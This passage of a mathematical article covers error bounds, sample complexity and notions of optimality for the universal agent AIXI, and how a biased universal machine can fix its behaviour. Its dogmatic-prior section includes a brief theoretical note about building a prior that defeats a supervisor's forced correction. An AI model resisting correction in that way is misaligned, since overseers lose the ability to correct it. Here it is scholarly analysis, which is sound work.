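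In 2009 Hutter still listed the question as open, called it important for the theory, and described his own bound as weak and very restricted. It is unclear whether anyone has improved on that bound since. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a related result about a universal predictor of the combined sequence of actions and percepts. If the environment is deterministic and the percepts never stop, the probability this predictor gives to the actual next percept tends to 1. The theorem gives no bound on the number of errors along the way, and according to the paper, its underlying result on predicting selected bits is unlikely to extend to sources with randomness.

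### When the history describes the environment

Hutter also argues that even an exponential bound can become useful after some time. Let $K(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ be the length of the shortest program that specifies $\mu$ given the history as input. Suppose a theorem limits an agent's lifetime errors to about $2^{K(\mu)}$. Hutter expects the limit on errors from step $t$ onwards to be about $2^{K(\mu\mid h_{<t})}$. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and the history leaves only 10 of them unknown, the limit on further errors is about 1,000 instead of $10^{301}$.

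In OnlyOne, for instance, a sign might display the name of the rewarded action. The agent does not start out knowing that the sign is reliable. But a program that displays one name and rewards an unrelated action must contain both names, so it is about 20 bits longer than a program that displays and rewards the same action, and has about a millionth of the weight. Once the agent sees the sign, the displayed action is therefore by far the most probable single candidate.

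The argument requires the environment to provide the information. The original OnlyOne environment has no sign, and half a million failures reveal only one bit. Hutter assumes that enough information arrives early and doesn't derive it from other properties of $\mu$.

He applies similar reasoning to learning from examples. A teacher shows the agent pairs, such as an object and one of its properties, and sometimes leaves out the second part, which the agent must fill in to earn a reward. One of his examples has 18 objects that differ in size, colour and shape. The pairs themselves show which object has which property, so short programs that reproduce the pairs come to contain this relation. The agent then needs the rewards only to learn that it should complete the pairs, and the program for doing so adds a constant number of bits.

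Without the examples, the rewards would have to provide all the information about the relation. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and much less if the agent nearly always fails at first. To learn a relation of 1,000 bits, the agent would therefore need at least about 1,000 steps, and possibly far more. Examples that carry 10 new bits each could provide the same information in about 100 steps. Hutter uses this argument to explain informally why AIXI should learn faster from examples, but he gives no bound on its errors.

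### Finite classes of environments

Rigorous bounds exist if the agent knows that the true environment belongs to a finite class. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, allow any $N$ environments, whose percepts may depend on the whole history. They count the steps at which

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})>\varepsilon$$

The sample complexity of a policy is a number $N$ such that, in every environment in the class, this count exceeds $N$ with probability less than $\delta$. Both values are calculated from the agent's current history onward, so traps don't rule out a finite bound.

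Their algorithm, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible. At each step it considers the policies that are optimal in some environment of the class, and finds the one whose value differs most between two plausible environments. If the difference is more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with the two predicted values. It removes an environment from the list once that environment's predictions have been wrong by more than chance can reasonably explain. If no difference is that large, MERL takes the best action for the first environment on the list.

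This rule addresses lasting underestimates of the best policy's value, which on-policy convergence does not correct. MERL stops exploring only when each candidate for the best policy has nearly the same value across all plausible environments, so the policy it chooses is nearly optimal as long as the true environment is among them.

The main theorem bounds MERL's sample complexity, up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, by

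$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is measured on a scale where values lie between 0 and 1. Lattimore and colleagues don't rescale the value, so their formula has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Their lower bound uses $N$ environments that resemble a slot machine with $N$ arms, where a different arm is slightly better than the rest in each environment. For some constant factor, every agent needs at least

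$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac1\delta$$

steps in the worst case. This is OnlyOne with added chance. The agent must examine all $N$ arms, detecting an advantage of size $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, and the outcome of a trial lasts for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

The constants in the upper bound are very large. For 100 environments, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about $2\times10^{15}$ suboptimal steps, although $N/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)\big)$ is only $10^6$. The bound is useful for its dependence on $N$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$.

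In the problem with the safe arm and the unknown arm, $N=2$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, MERL pulls the unknown arm in about 28 phases of 44 steps each, or about 1,200 times, before it rejects one of the two environments. One pull would have been enough, but MERL's test doesn't use the fact that both environments are deterministic. If the arm is bad, MERL loses about 740 in reward. The cautious Bayesian agent avoids that loss, but its sample complexity in the same class is infinite, since it never tries the arm even if the arm is good. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to AIXI or to Bayesian agents in general.

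A predictor that gives equal weight to $N$ deterministic sequences makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, whereas the agent's bound grows linearly with $N$. With $2^K$ environments, each taking about $K$ bits to describe, the predictor's bound is proportional to $K$ and the agent's to $2^K$.

If the environments share enough structure, an agent can do much better than the general bound. A deterministic Markov decision process with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs, each leading to one of 10 states, so there are $10^{40}$ such processes with the rewards fixed. But the first time the agent tries an action in a given state, it learns where that pair leads and eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining processes. An error can therefore be as informative here as it is in prediction.

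Leike cites a regret bound by Auer and colleagues for processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Over $m$ steps, the bound is $DS\sqrt{Am}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $D$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With $D=10$, $S=10$, $A=4$ and $m=10^8$, this formula gives two million, or 2 per cent of $m$.

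Lattimore and colleagues extend their result to some infinite classes. They define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If the class is compact under this distance, finitely many groups of environments cover it, and every member of a group is within $\varepsilon$ of the group's centre. A modified MERL tests whole groups, and the same bound holds, where $N$ is now the number of groups and the accuracy is $2\varepsilon$.

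The class of all computable environments isn't compact, and no agent has a finite sample complexity that holds for every environment in it. No single number limits a predictor's mistakes on all computable sequences either, so this fact alone doesn't distinguish action from prediction. Solomonoff's bound covers all computable sequences by growing with $K(\mu)$.

Lattimore and colleagues also point out a flaw in sample complexity as a standard. In some classes, an agent could minimise its sample complexity by going straight into a trap, where it would receive little reward for ever but never again act suboptimally. MERL doesn't do this, so its sample complexity is worse in such classes, which they blame on the criterion and not the algorithm.

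The table leaves out constant factors and, for finite classes and Markov decision processes, logarithmic ones. $L$ is the informed predictor's loss.

| Task | Quantity | Bound | Example with $K(\mu)=20$ or $N=2^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a deterministic sequence | wrong guesses | at most $K(\mu)$ | 20 |
| Predicting a random source | expected extra loss | at most $2\ln2\,K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L\ln2\,K(\mu)}$ | 772 for $L=10{,}000$ |
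| AIXI guessing a deterministic sequence, one step ahead | wrong guesses | at most $2^{K(\mu)}$ | about 1 million |
| OnlyOne, any deterministic policy | wrong actions in the worst case | at least $N-1$ | 1,048,575 |
| HeavenHell, any policy | regret over $m$ steps in the worst case | at least $m/2$ | grows without limit |
| Finite class, MERL | steps with a gap above $\varepsilon$ | at most $N/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)\big)$ | $10^{10}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ |
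| Finite class, any agent | the same, for the hardest classes | at least $N/\big(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)\big)$ | $10^{10}$ for the same values |
| Markov decision process without traps | regret over $m$ steps | at most $DS\sqrt{Am}$ | depends on states and actions, not on $K(\mu)$ |
| All computable environments, any agent | steps with a gap above $\varepsilon$ | no finite bound for the whole class | none |

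## The senses in which AIXI is optimal

Although no useful bound on AIXI's lost reward depends on $K(\mu)$ alone, Hutter has proved several theorems under which AIXI, or an agent built in the same way, counts as optimal. They all rest on one identity. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ stand for the value at the start, before any history. The mixture is a weighted sum of environments, and value is an average of rewards, so

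$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

A policy's value in the mixture is therefore the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. An agent acts in only one of them, so how much each theorem tells us about the agent's performance depends on how much this average implies about a single environment.

### Optimality by construction

AIXI's policy $\pi^{\xi}$ maximises $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$ by definition, so no other policy has a higher average reward over all computable environments under the weights in $\xi$. This property is called Bayes-optimality, and proving it only requires showing that a maximum exists.

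Hutter suggests that one may accept this as all the optimality AIXI needs, as statisticians do in simpler problems. His main comparison is the bandit problem, in which each of several arms gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian who initially considers every value of this probability equally likely can calculate the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. John Gittins found that this policy has a simple form: it always pulls the arm with the highest index, where each arm's index depends only on its own record. The index is the certain reward per step that would be exactly as attractive as the arm, if the agent could switch to the certain reward at any time. For an untried arm and a discount factor of 0.9, the index is about 0.70, which is higher than the arm's expected reward of 0.5 because it includes the value of what the agent may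 learn.

Hutter notes that Gittins' solution is widely regarded as optimal, although justified alternatives exist. For AIXI, the unknown is a computable environment instead of a probability, and the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ replace the uniform distribution. On this view, a theorem that compares AIXI with an agent that knows $\mu$ only measures how much harder a task becomes when $\mu$ is unknown, and doesn't test AIXI itself.

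Gittins' solution also shows that Bayes-optimality guarantees little about any single environment, because bad luck can again end the agent's exploration. Suppose the alternative is a safe arm that always pays 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a uniform distribution, the agent tries the uncertain arm first. If that pull pays nothing, a second pull is worth at most 0.593, so the agent never tries the arm again. This happens one time in ten even if the arm pays with probability 0.9. No policy does better on average over the uniform distribution, but in this environment the agent's regret grows in proportion to time.

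*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on machine intelligence beyond the human level that Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI's optimality as an average of this kind. It says that AIXI doesn't achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. It adds that AIXI "inherits the optimality guarantees from Solomonoff Induction". In context, this statement concerns prediction rather than reward, because the report goes on to explain that Solomonoff induction has the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments.

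In that form the inherited guarantee is also true by construction, because a forecaster minimizes expected logarithmic loss under $\xi$ by reporting $\xi$'s own probabilities. Solomonoff's theorem is stronger because it limits the error in each environment separately. It carries over to AIXI for the percepts that follow AIXI's own actions. But neither result limits lost reward, as the million accurately predicted failures in OnlyOne show.

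AIXI stops exploring when the expected gain from exploring no longer exceeds the reward it expects to give up, which can happen while it is still quite uncertain about the environment. The cautious agent with the safe arm and a probability of 0.10 for the good case never starts exploring. Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI solves the problem of exploration automatically and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about the environment, which is a less exact description.

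### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy has at least as high a value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proved that the Bayes-optimal policy for any mixture has this property. Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ were at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Since all weights are positive, it would follow that

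$$V^{\tilde\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\;>\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu}=V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\xi}$$

But $\pi^{\xi}$ has the highest value in $\xi$, so there is no such $\tilde\pi$.

In a small class, the criterion can rule out a foolish policy. The table uses the earlier example of a safe arm with a reward of 0.6 and an unknown arm, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Arm always pays 1 | Arm always pays 0 | Arm pays 0 once, then always 1 |
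|---|---|---|---|
| Always the unknown arm | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Unknown arm until it first pays 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unknown arm until it has paid 0 twice | 1 | 0.486 | 0.9 |
| Always the safe arm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the class contains only the environments where the arm always gives the same reward, pulling the unknown arm forever is not Pareto optimal, because stopping at the first 0 does equally well if the arm is good and much better if it is bad. If the class also contains the environment in the last column, stopping at the first 0 does worse than pulling forever in that environment, but stopping at the second 0 still does at least as well in every environment. Stopping at the second 0 would in turn do worse in an environment where the arm gives 0 twice before it gives 1, and the class of all computable environments contains such an environment for every number of initial 0s.

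Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value than $\pi$ in some environment, the two policies must differ, so there is a shortest history $h'$ that both can produce and after which they choose different actions. Another environment reproduces the percepts of $h'$ and then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. There $\pi$ has the higher value, so $\tilde\pi$ isn't at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a first difference at step 100, $\pi$ is ahead by $0.99^{99}\approx0.37$.

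Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because each favors $\pi$ over a challenger. A program for a buddy environment needs only the finite history $h'$ and a single action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random by rewarding an action that $\pi$ takes with a higher probability than the challenger does. Buddy environments also need only finitely many hidden states, so the result holds even in much smaller classes of environments.

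An agent that repeats a single action forever is therefore just as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Hutter presented Pareto optimality only as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every policy meets it in this class of environments.

Prediction has the same problem. With discounted rewards, every deterministic rule for guessing bits is Pareto optimal over the computable sequences. For any rival rule, there is a computable sequence that matches the original rule's guesses for a long time after the two rules first differ. On that sequence, the rival loses a reward at the first difference and can catch up only much later, when the remaining discount weight is too small to make up the loss. This does no harm to Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff's bound still limits its errors on each computable sequence, but AIXI has no such bound on lost reward.

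### Balanced Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

A designer might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others. Pareto optimality doesn't rule out such an improvement, so Hutter proposed a stricter condition, balanced Pareto optimality. It requires that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\big(V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu}-V^{\pi}_{\nu}\big)\ge0$$

By linearity, the left side equals $V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\xi}-V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. This difference cannot be negative because $\pi^{\xi}$ maximises value in $\xi$, so the condition expresses Bayes-optimality as a sum.

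Writing it this way does reveal the terms on which another policy can beat AIXI. Suppose a policy does worse than AIXI in only one environment $\lambda$, by an amount $\delta$. Its gain in any other environment $\eta$ is then at most

$$\delta\,\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\eta)}=\delta\,2^{K(\eta)-K(\lambda)}$$

If $\lambda$ has a complexity of 20 bits and $\delta$ is 0.001, the gain in another 20-bit environment is at most 0.001. In a 30-bit environment the bound is 1.024, which is no restriction because values lie between 0 and 1. AIXI's weighted average therefore protects it well in simple environments but hardly at all in more complex ones.

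In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter made the same average into a measure of intelligence. Their informal definition was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Formally, the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

Leike points out that maximal intelligence in this sense, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal value in the mixture at the start are therefore the same property. AIXI has the highest possible score, but the score was defined as the quantity AIXI maximises, so it is not independent evidence that AIXI is optimal.

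Hutter had earlier defined a similar order of intelligence, in which one policy ranks at least as high as another if its value in $\xi$ is at least as high after every history. He believed this order was reliable but had no proof, and he remarked that a proof would also show AIXI to be universally optimal. Proving the order reliable would require justifying the average itself as a standard, which the theorems about the average assume.

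The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some computable environments always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0. A very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, because an agent that minimises reward would maximise it if the rewards were inverted. The agent that minimises expected reward in $\xi$ has the lowest score, and Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's "twin sister".

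No computable policy reaches AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close. Leike and Hutter construct such a policy by storing AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table and repeating a fixed action afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table for 459 steps brings the score within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table is finite but enormous, since it needs an entry for every possible history over those steps. After step 459 the agent ignores everything it observes, and this barely affects its score. We can therefore infer very little about an agent's long-run behavior from a nearly perfect score. The score also depends on the choice of universal machine.

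### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter's self-optimising theorem provides a guarantee for each environment separately, whatever positive weights the mixture uses, but it requires a condition on the class of environments. Suppose the class is countable and some policy $\tilde\pi$ has an average reward that approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. Then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class does so too. The existence of such a policy is obviously necessary, and Hutter showed that it is also sufficient.

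The proof uses linearity once more. Consider an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, and let $V$ be its average reward per step. For the true environment $\mu$,

$$w(\mu)\big(V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}\big)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\big(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\nu}\big)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\big(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\big)$$

The left inequality holds because no policy's value exceeds the optimal value, so every term in the sum is at least zero. The right one holds because $\pi^{\xi}$ has the highest weighted average value of all policies.

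We still need to show that the last sum tends to zero as $m$ grows. We can choose finitely many environments that carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the weight. Once $m$ is large enough, $\tilde\pi$ falls short by less than $\varepsilon$ in each of them. The others together contribute at most $\varepsilon$, so the sum is below $2\varepsilon$. Dividing by $w(\mu)$, which is positive and doesn't depend on $m$, completes the proof.

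The two-arm problem illustrates the theorem. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown arm gives either always 1 or always 0, and the agent assigns probability 0.10 to the good case, where it gives 1. A policy that tries the unknown arm once loses nothing in the good case and $0.6/m$ per step in the bad one, a weighted average of $0.54/m$. By the theorem's inequality, the Bayes-optimal agent falls short by at most $5.4/m$ per step in the good case. At $m=14$ this limit is 0.386. An agent that never tried the unknown arm would fall short by 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal agent must try it if its lifetime is 14 steps. With a shorter lifetime, it stays with the safe arm.

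This argument loosens the bound by a factor of $1/w(\mu)$. If $\tilde\pi$ comes within $\Delta(m)$ of the optimum in every environment, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within $\Delta(m)/w(\mu)$. With weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the factor is $2^{K(\mu)}$, or about a million for an environment of 20 bits. Solomonoff's bound contains only the logarithm of the weight, so it is proportional to $K(\mu)$. Even where the self-optimising theorem applies, then, its rate can be exponentially worse than the one for prediction.

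The undiscounted theorem also compares a series of different agents, each with a lifetime fixed in advance, so it doesn't describe a single agent that improves with age. Hutter therefore proved a discounted version, in which a single policy's value gap $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^{\xi}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ tends to zero with probability 1.

The inequality now contains the current weights $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})$ instead of the starting weights, so the argument requires that the weight of $\mu$ not tend to zero. This holds because the ratio of the history's probability under $\mu$ to its probability under $\xi$ tends to a positive limit with probability 1, as in the proof of on-policy convergence. The chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 per cent.

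The condition on the class becomes stricter. For large $t$, there must be a policy that gets close to the optimal value from step $t$ onwards, whatever actions came before. If the earlier actions revealed nothing useful, this policy has to do all its exploring after step $t$, and the value lost to exploration must be a vanishing share of the remaining value. The next 100 steps always carry about 63 per cent of the remaining weight with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.01 per cent at step 1,000,000 with $\gamma_k=1/k^2$. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when the effective horizon grows, and does not cover many ordinary learning problems under geometric discounting.

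If the cautious agent gives the good case a probability of 0.10, postponing the trial by one step loses an expected 0.04 times the weight of the current step. It also moves a possible failed trial to a step with less weight, which gains 0.54 times the difference between the two weights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference is always a tenth of the current weight, so postponing gains 0.054 times that weight and loses only 0.04 times it, and the agent postpones forever. With weights of $1/k^2$, the relative difference shrinks as the agent gets older, and the agent pulls the unknown arm at step 26. If it gives the good case a probability of only 0.001, it waits until about step 3,000 to pull the arm.

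### Classes with self-optimising policies

The undiscounted theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments because of the choice between heaven and hell. The discounted version measures the gap from the current history, so a wrong first action doesn't count against a policy. But it doesn't apply to this class either. If the comparison policies it requires existed, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap would tend to zero in every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy can achieve this.

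Hutter lists several narrower classes that do allow self-optimising policies:

- bandits, and processes that produce independent outcomes from a fixed distribution
- prediction problems and classification tasks
- repeated games and other environments made up of independent episodes
- ergodic Markov decision processes, including those where the next percept depends on a fixed number of previous cycles
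- some classes of partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent doesn't see the state directly

Hutter defines a Markov decision process as ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. To show that self-optimising policies exist for this class, he outlines a simple one. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, the agent acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that is optimal for those estimates. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime. The error in the estimates is proportional to one over the square root of the number of random steps, which is also $m^{-1/3}$. A longer random phase would therefore increase the loss from acting at random, and a shorter one would increase the loss from estimation error. For a lifetime of a million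 steps, the agent explores for about 10,000, and each loss is of the order of 1 per cent.

The constant in front can be enormous. Hutter's argument relies on random actions eventually leading the agent to every state. For a process with 10 states and 4 actions, where every possible transition has probability at least 1/2, his lower bound on the chance of reaching a given state within nine steps is $(1/8)^9$, or one in 134 million. Actual processes may be much easier to explore, but Hutter doesn't assume this in his proof.

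Combined with the self-optimising theorem, this shows that a Bayesian agent with a mixture over a countable class of ergodic processes approaches the optimal average, at a rate of at least $m^{-1/3}$ if the class is finite. With a suitable discount function such as $1/k^2$, a single policy is self-optimising. Hutter describes it as the first purely Bayesian policy with this property for ergodic processes, since earlier policies were hand-crafted, had a lifetime fixed in advance or used geometric discounting. The set of all ergodic processes is uncountable, but those with rational transition probabilities are countable and can approximate any other as closely as desired.

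Ryabko and Hutter showed that self-optimising policies exist for countable classes of value-stable environments, which extend well beyond Markov processes. If the best average reward attainable in $m$ steps also tends to the long-run average that such a policy reaches, Hutter's theorem applies, and the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over the class is self-optimising too.

Hutter also looked for properties of $\mu$ that might lead to a bound for AIXI with its full mixture. He called them separability concepts and ordered them roughly by generality. Passive environments and those made up of independent episodes are among the most restrictive. Markovian environments are more general, and so are uniform ones, in which accurate predictions for the action taken lead to accurate predictions for the other actions. An environment is forgetful if its probabilities eventually stop depending on the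 earliest cycles. It is asymptotically learnable if the fraction of AIXI's decisions that are wrong tends to zero.

Most of these concepts served as a research programme, and few came with theorems about AIXI. Hutter claimed that AIXI can asymptotically learn every environment "of relevance". He added the qualifier because he couldn't rule out strange exceptions, but he didn't define relevance.

Another of his concepts is farsightedness, which means that the best action converges as the agent's lifetime increases. One of his examples shows that farsightedness doesn't guarantee good performance. In it, an agent that works for $\sqrt l$ days in a row can then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays give a reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The best plan for longer lifetimes also starts with work, so the best action converges. But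 an agent that takes the limit of an infinite lifetime at every step will always work and never collect a reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

### A different mixture is a different agent

The self-optimising theorem applies to an agent whose mixture contains only environments of one class, such as bandits or ergodic Markov decision processes, so it does not show that AIXI is self-optimising in that class. Hutter notes that this approach gives each class its own agent, whereas AIXI uses the same mixture for every task.

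The proof fails for AIXI even if the true environment is a simple bandit. For AIXI, the sum in the inequality runs over all computable environments, and a policy that learns bandits well has a lasting shortfall in many of them. The sum therefore doesn't tend to zero, and neither does the upper bound it gives on AIXI's shortfall in the bandit.

Adding one hypothesis to the two-arm problem is enough to change the outcome. Suppose that, in a third environment, a single pull of the unknown arm makes both arms pay 0 forever. The agent gives this trap a weight $q$ and divides the rest between the good and bad cases in the ratio of one to nine, as before. Trying the unknown arm then has a value of at most

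$$(1-q)(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.6)=0.64\,(1-q)$$

This is below the safe arm's 0.6 whenever $q$ is above 1/16. An agent that gives the trap a weight of 7 per cent therefore never tries the unknown arm, whatever its lifetime or discount function. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 in all three environments until the agent tries the other arm, so the weight of the trap never falls. If the unknown arm is good, the agent loses 0.4 in reward at every step. An agent without the trap in its mixture tries the unknown arm if its lifetime is at least 14 steps.

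AIXI's mixture contains such traps for every action the agent could take, and each trap's weight depends on the length of its program on the chosen universal machine.

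## How the choice of universal machine can fix AIXI's behaviour

The universal machine determines the length of each hypothesis's program, and therefore the hypothesis's weight. In prediction, changing the machine adds only a constant to the error bound. In 2009 Hutter thought that AIXI would also be essentially independent of the machine. "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet", he wrote, and he ranked the question last in importance among his open problems.

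In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that, for any computable policy, some universal machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold, which can be as low as one likes. AIXI therefore has no invariance theorem limiting how much the choice of machine can change its behaviour. Peter Sunehag and Hutter had anticipated in 2014 that a bad machine could have drastic effects, and informal online discussions had raised much the same problem before the 2015 paper.

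### How a machine can favour a hypothesis

One can easily build a universal machine that favours a particular hypothesis. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example. Suppose the string $s$ records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine $U$, the probability of $s$ is almost certainly about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ if its program is the single bit 0, and runs the rest of the program on $U$ if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, because it can run every program for $U$ with one extra bit at the start, but it gives $s$ a probability of more than 1/2.

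Leike and Hutter state that if $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any environment in its class, then $q\xi+q'\rho$ is also a universal mixture for all rational numbers $q>0$ and $q'\ge0$ with $q+q'\le1$. A universal mixture can therefore give any single environment in the class any weight below 1.

A predictor recovers from such a bias because the favoured hypothesis makes predictions about the sequence the predictor sees. If the true sequence isn't $s$, the first bit that differs from $s$ rules out Müller's favoured program. An agent, however, may never make the observation that would rule out a false hypothesis.

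### The indifference prior

One of Leike and Hutter's two constructions applies to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, to which later rewards don't matter. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine $U'$ treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask $s_{1:m}$. Wherever the mask has a 1, $U'$ swaps the two actions before it runs the rest of the program $p$ on $U$:

$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\;a_{1:t})=U(p,\;a_{1:t}\oplus s_{1:t})$$

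The symbol $\oplus$ stands for this swapping, and after step $m$ the mask has no effect. Since fair coin tosses produce the mask, the actions that reach $U$ are uniformly random, whatever the agent does. The probability of the percepts is then an average over all possible action sequences:

$$\xi'(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})=2^{-m}\sum_{s_{1:m}}\xi(e_{1:m}\mid s_{1:m})$$

The agent's actions don't appear on the right side, so every policy has the same value and is therefore optimal. For a lifetime of one step, suppose that under $\xi$ the probability of a reward of 1 is 0.9 after action 0 and 0.2 after action 1. Under $\xi'$ it is 0.55 after either action. Experience doesn't help in a longer lifetime, because each step has its own mask bit and knowing one bit doesn't help predict the next. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends only on its rule for breaking ties between equally good actions.

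This result does not show a difference between action and prediction, however. Every program for $U$ becomes $m$ bits longer on $U'$, so a lifetime of a million steps requires a bias of a million bits. Leike and Hutter point out that Solomonoff's predictor has a similar problem, because the bound on its mistakes guarantees nothing about the first $m$ guesses if the shortest program has more than $m$ bits. They also call $U'$ unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and because the theorem fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

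### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior needs far less bias and works with any discount function. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, a universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ by two rules:

- While the agent follows $\pi$, every percept has the same probability in $\nu$ as in $\xi$.
- From the agent's first departure from $\pi$ onwards, every reward is 0.

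Because $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to the class of environments in AIXI's mixture. The new mixture gives it most of the weight:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Let $h$ be a history in which the agent has always followed $\pi$. Then $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the percepts in $h$ the same probability. Writing $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ for these probabilities, the weight of $\nu$ after $h$ is

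$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{\tfrac12\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 0.990, both at the start and after a million steps. The original mixture keeps the remaining weight of 0.0099.

Now compare the agent's options. If it continues to follow $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same future, so $V^{\pi}_{\xi'}(h)=V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. If it takes any other action $b$, it receives nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, whatever it does afterwards. The value of departing is therefore at most

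$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(hb)\le\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot1<\varepsilon$$

Here $hb$ is the history $h$ followed by action $b$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, departing from $\pi$ has value at most 0.0099, so whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ exceeds 0.01, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent takes it, so the longer history still agrees with $\pi$, and the same argument applies at the next step with the same weights.

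Leike and Hutter chose the name because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology $\pi$. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the discount factor doesn't appear in the proof.

If the agent departed from $\pi$ once, any reward above 0 would rule out $\nu$, and the agent would continue as an ordinary AIXI with the mixture $\xi$. A supervisor could therefore correct this particular agent by forcing one such departure. But one can also construct a dogmatic prior for a policy that starts with exactly the actions the supervisor will force and becomes bad only later. The forced actions would then be part of $\pi$, so they would not test whether departing from it leads to zero reward.

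The agent follows $\pi$ only while its estimate of $\pi$'s value is above the threshold $\varepsilon$. By on-policy convergence, this estimate approaches the true value, so the agent can keep following a policy that earns 0.05 per step forever. Early bad luck might still push the estimate below a threshold of 0.01, leaving the agent free to deviate from $\pi$. Leike and Hutter rule this out for the first $k$ steps by choosing $\varepsilon$ smaller than every estimate that could occur in that time. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $k=459$, AIXI's value at the start is then within 0.01 of $\pi$'s value in every environment, computable or not.

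This stronger result can require more bias. If each percept is a single bit, a little over 459 bits of bias plus a constant are enough. For every sequence of 459 percepts, $\xi$ contains a program of about that length that prints the sequence and then gives a reward of 1 forever, so the estimate never falls below the program's weight.

### Seven bits of bias

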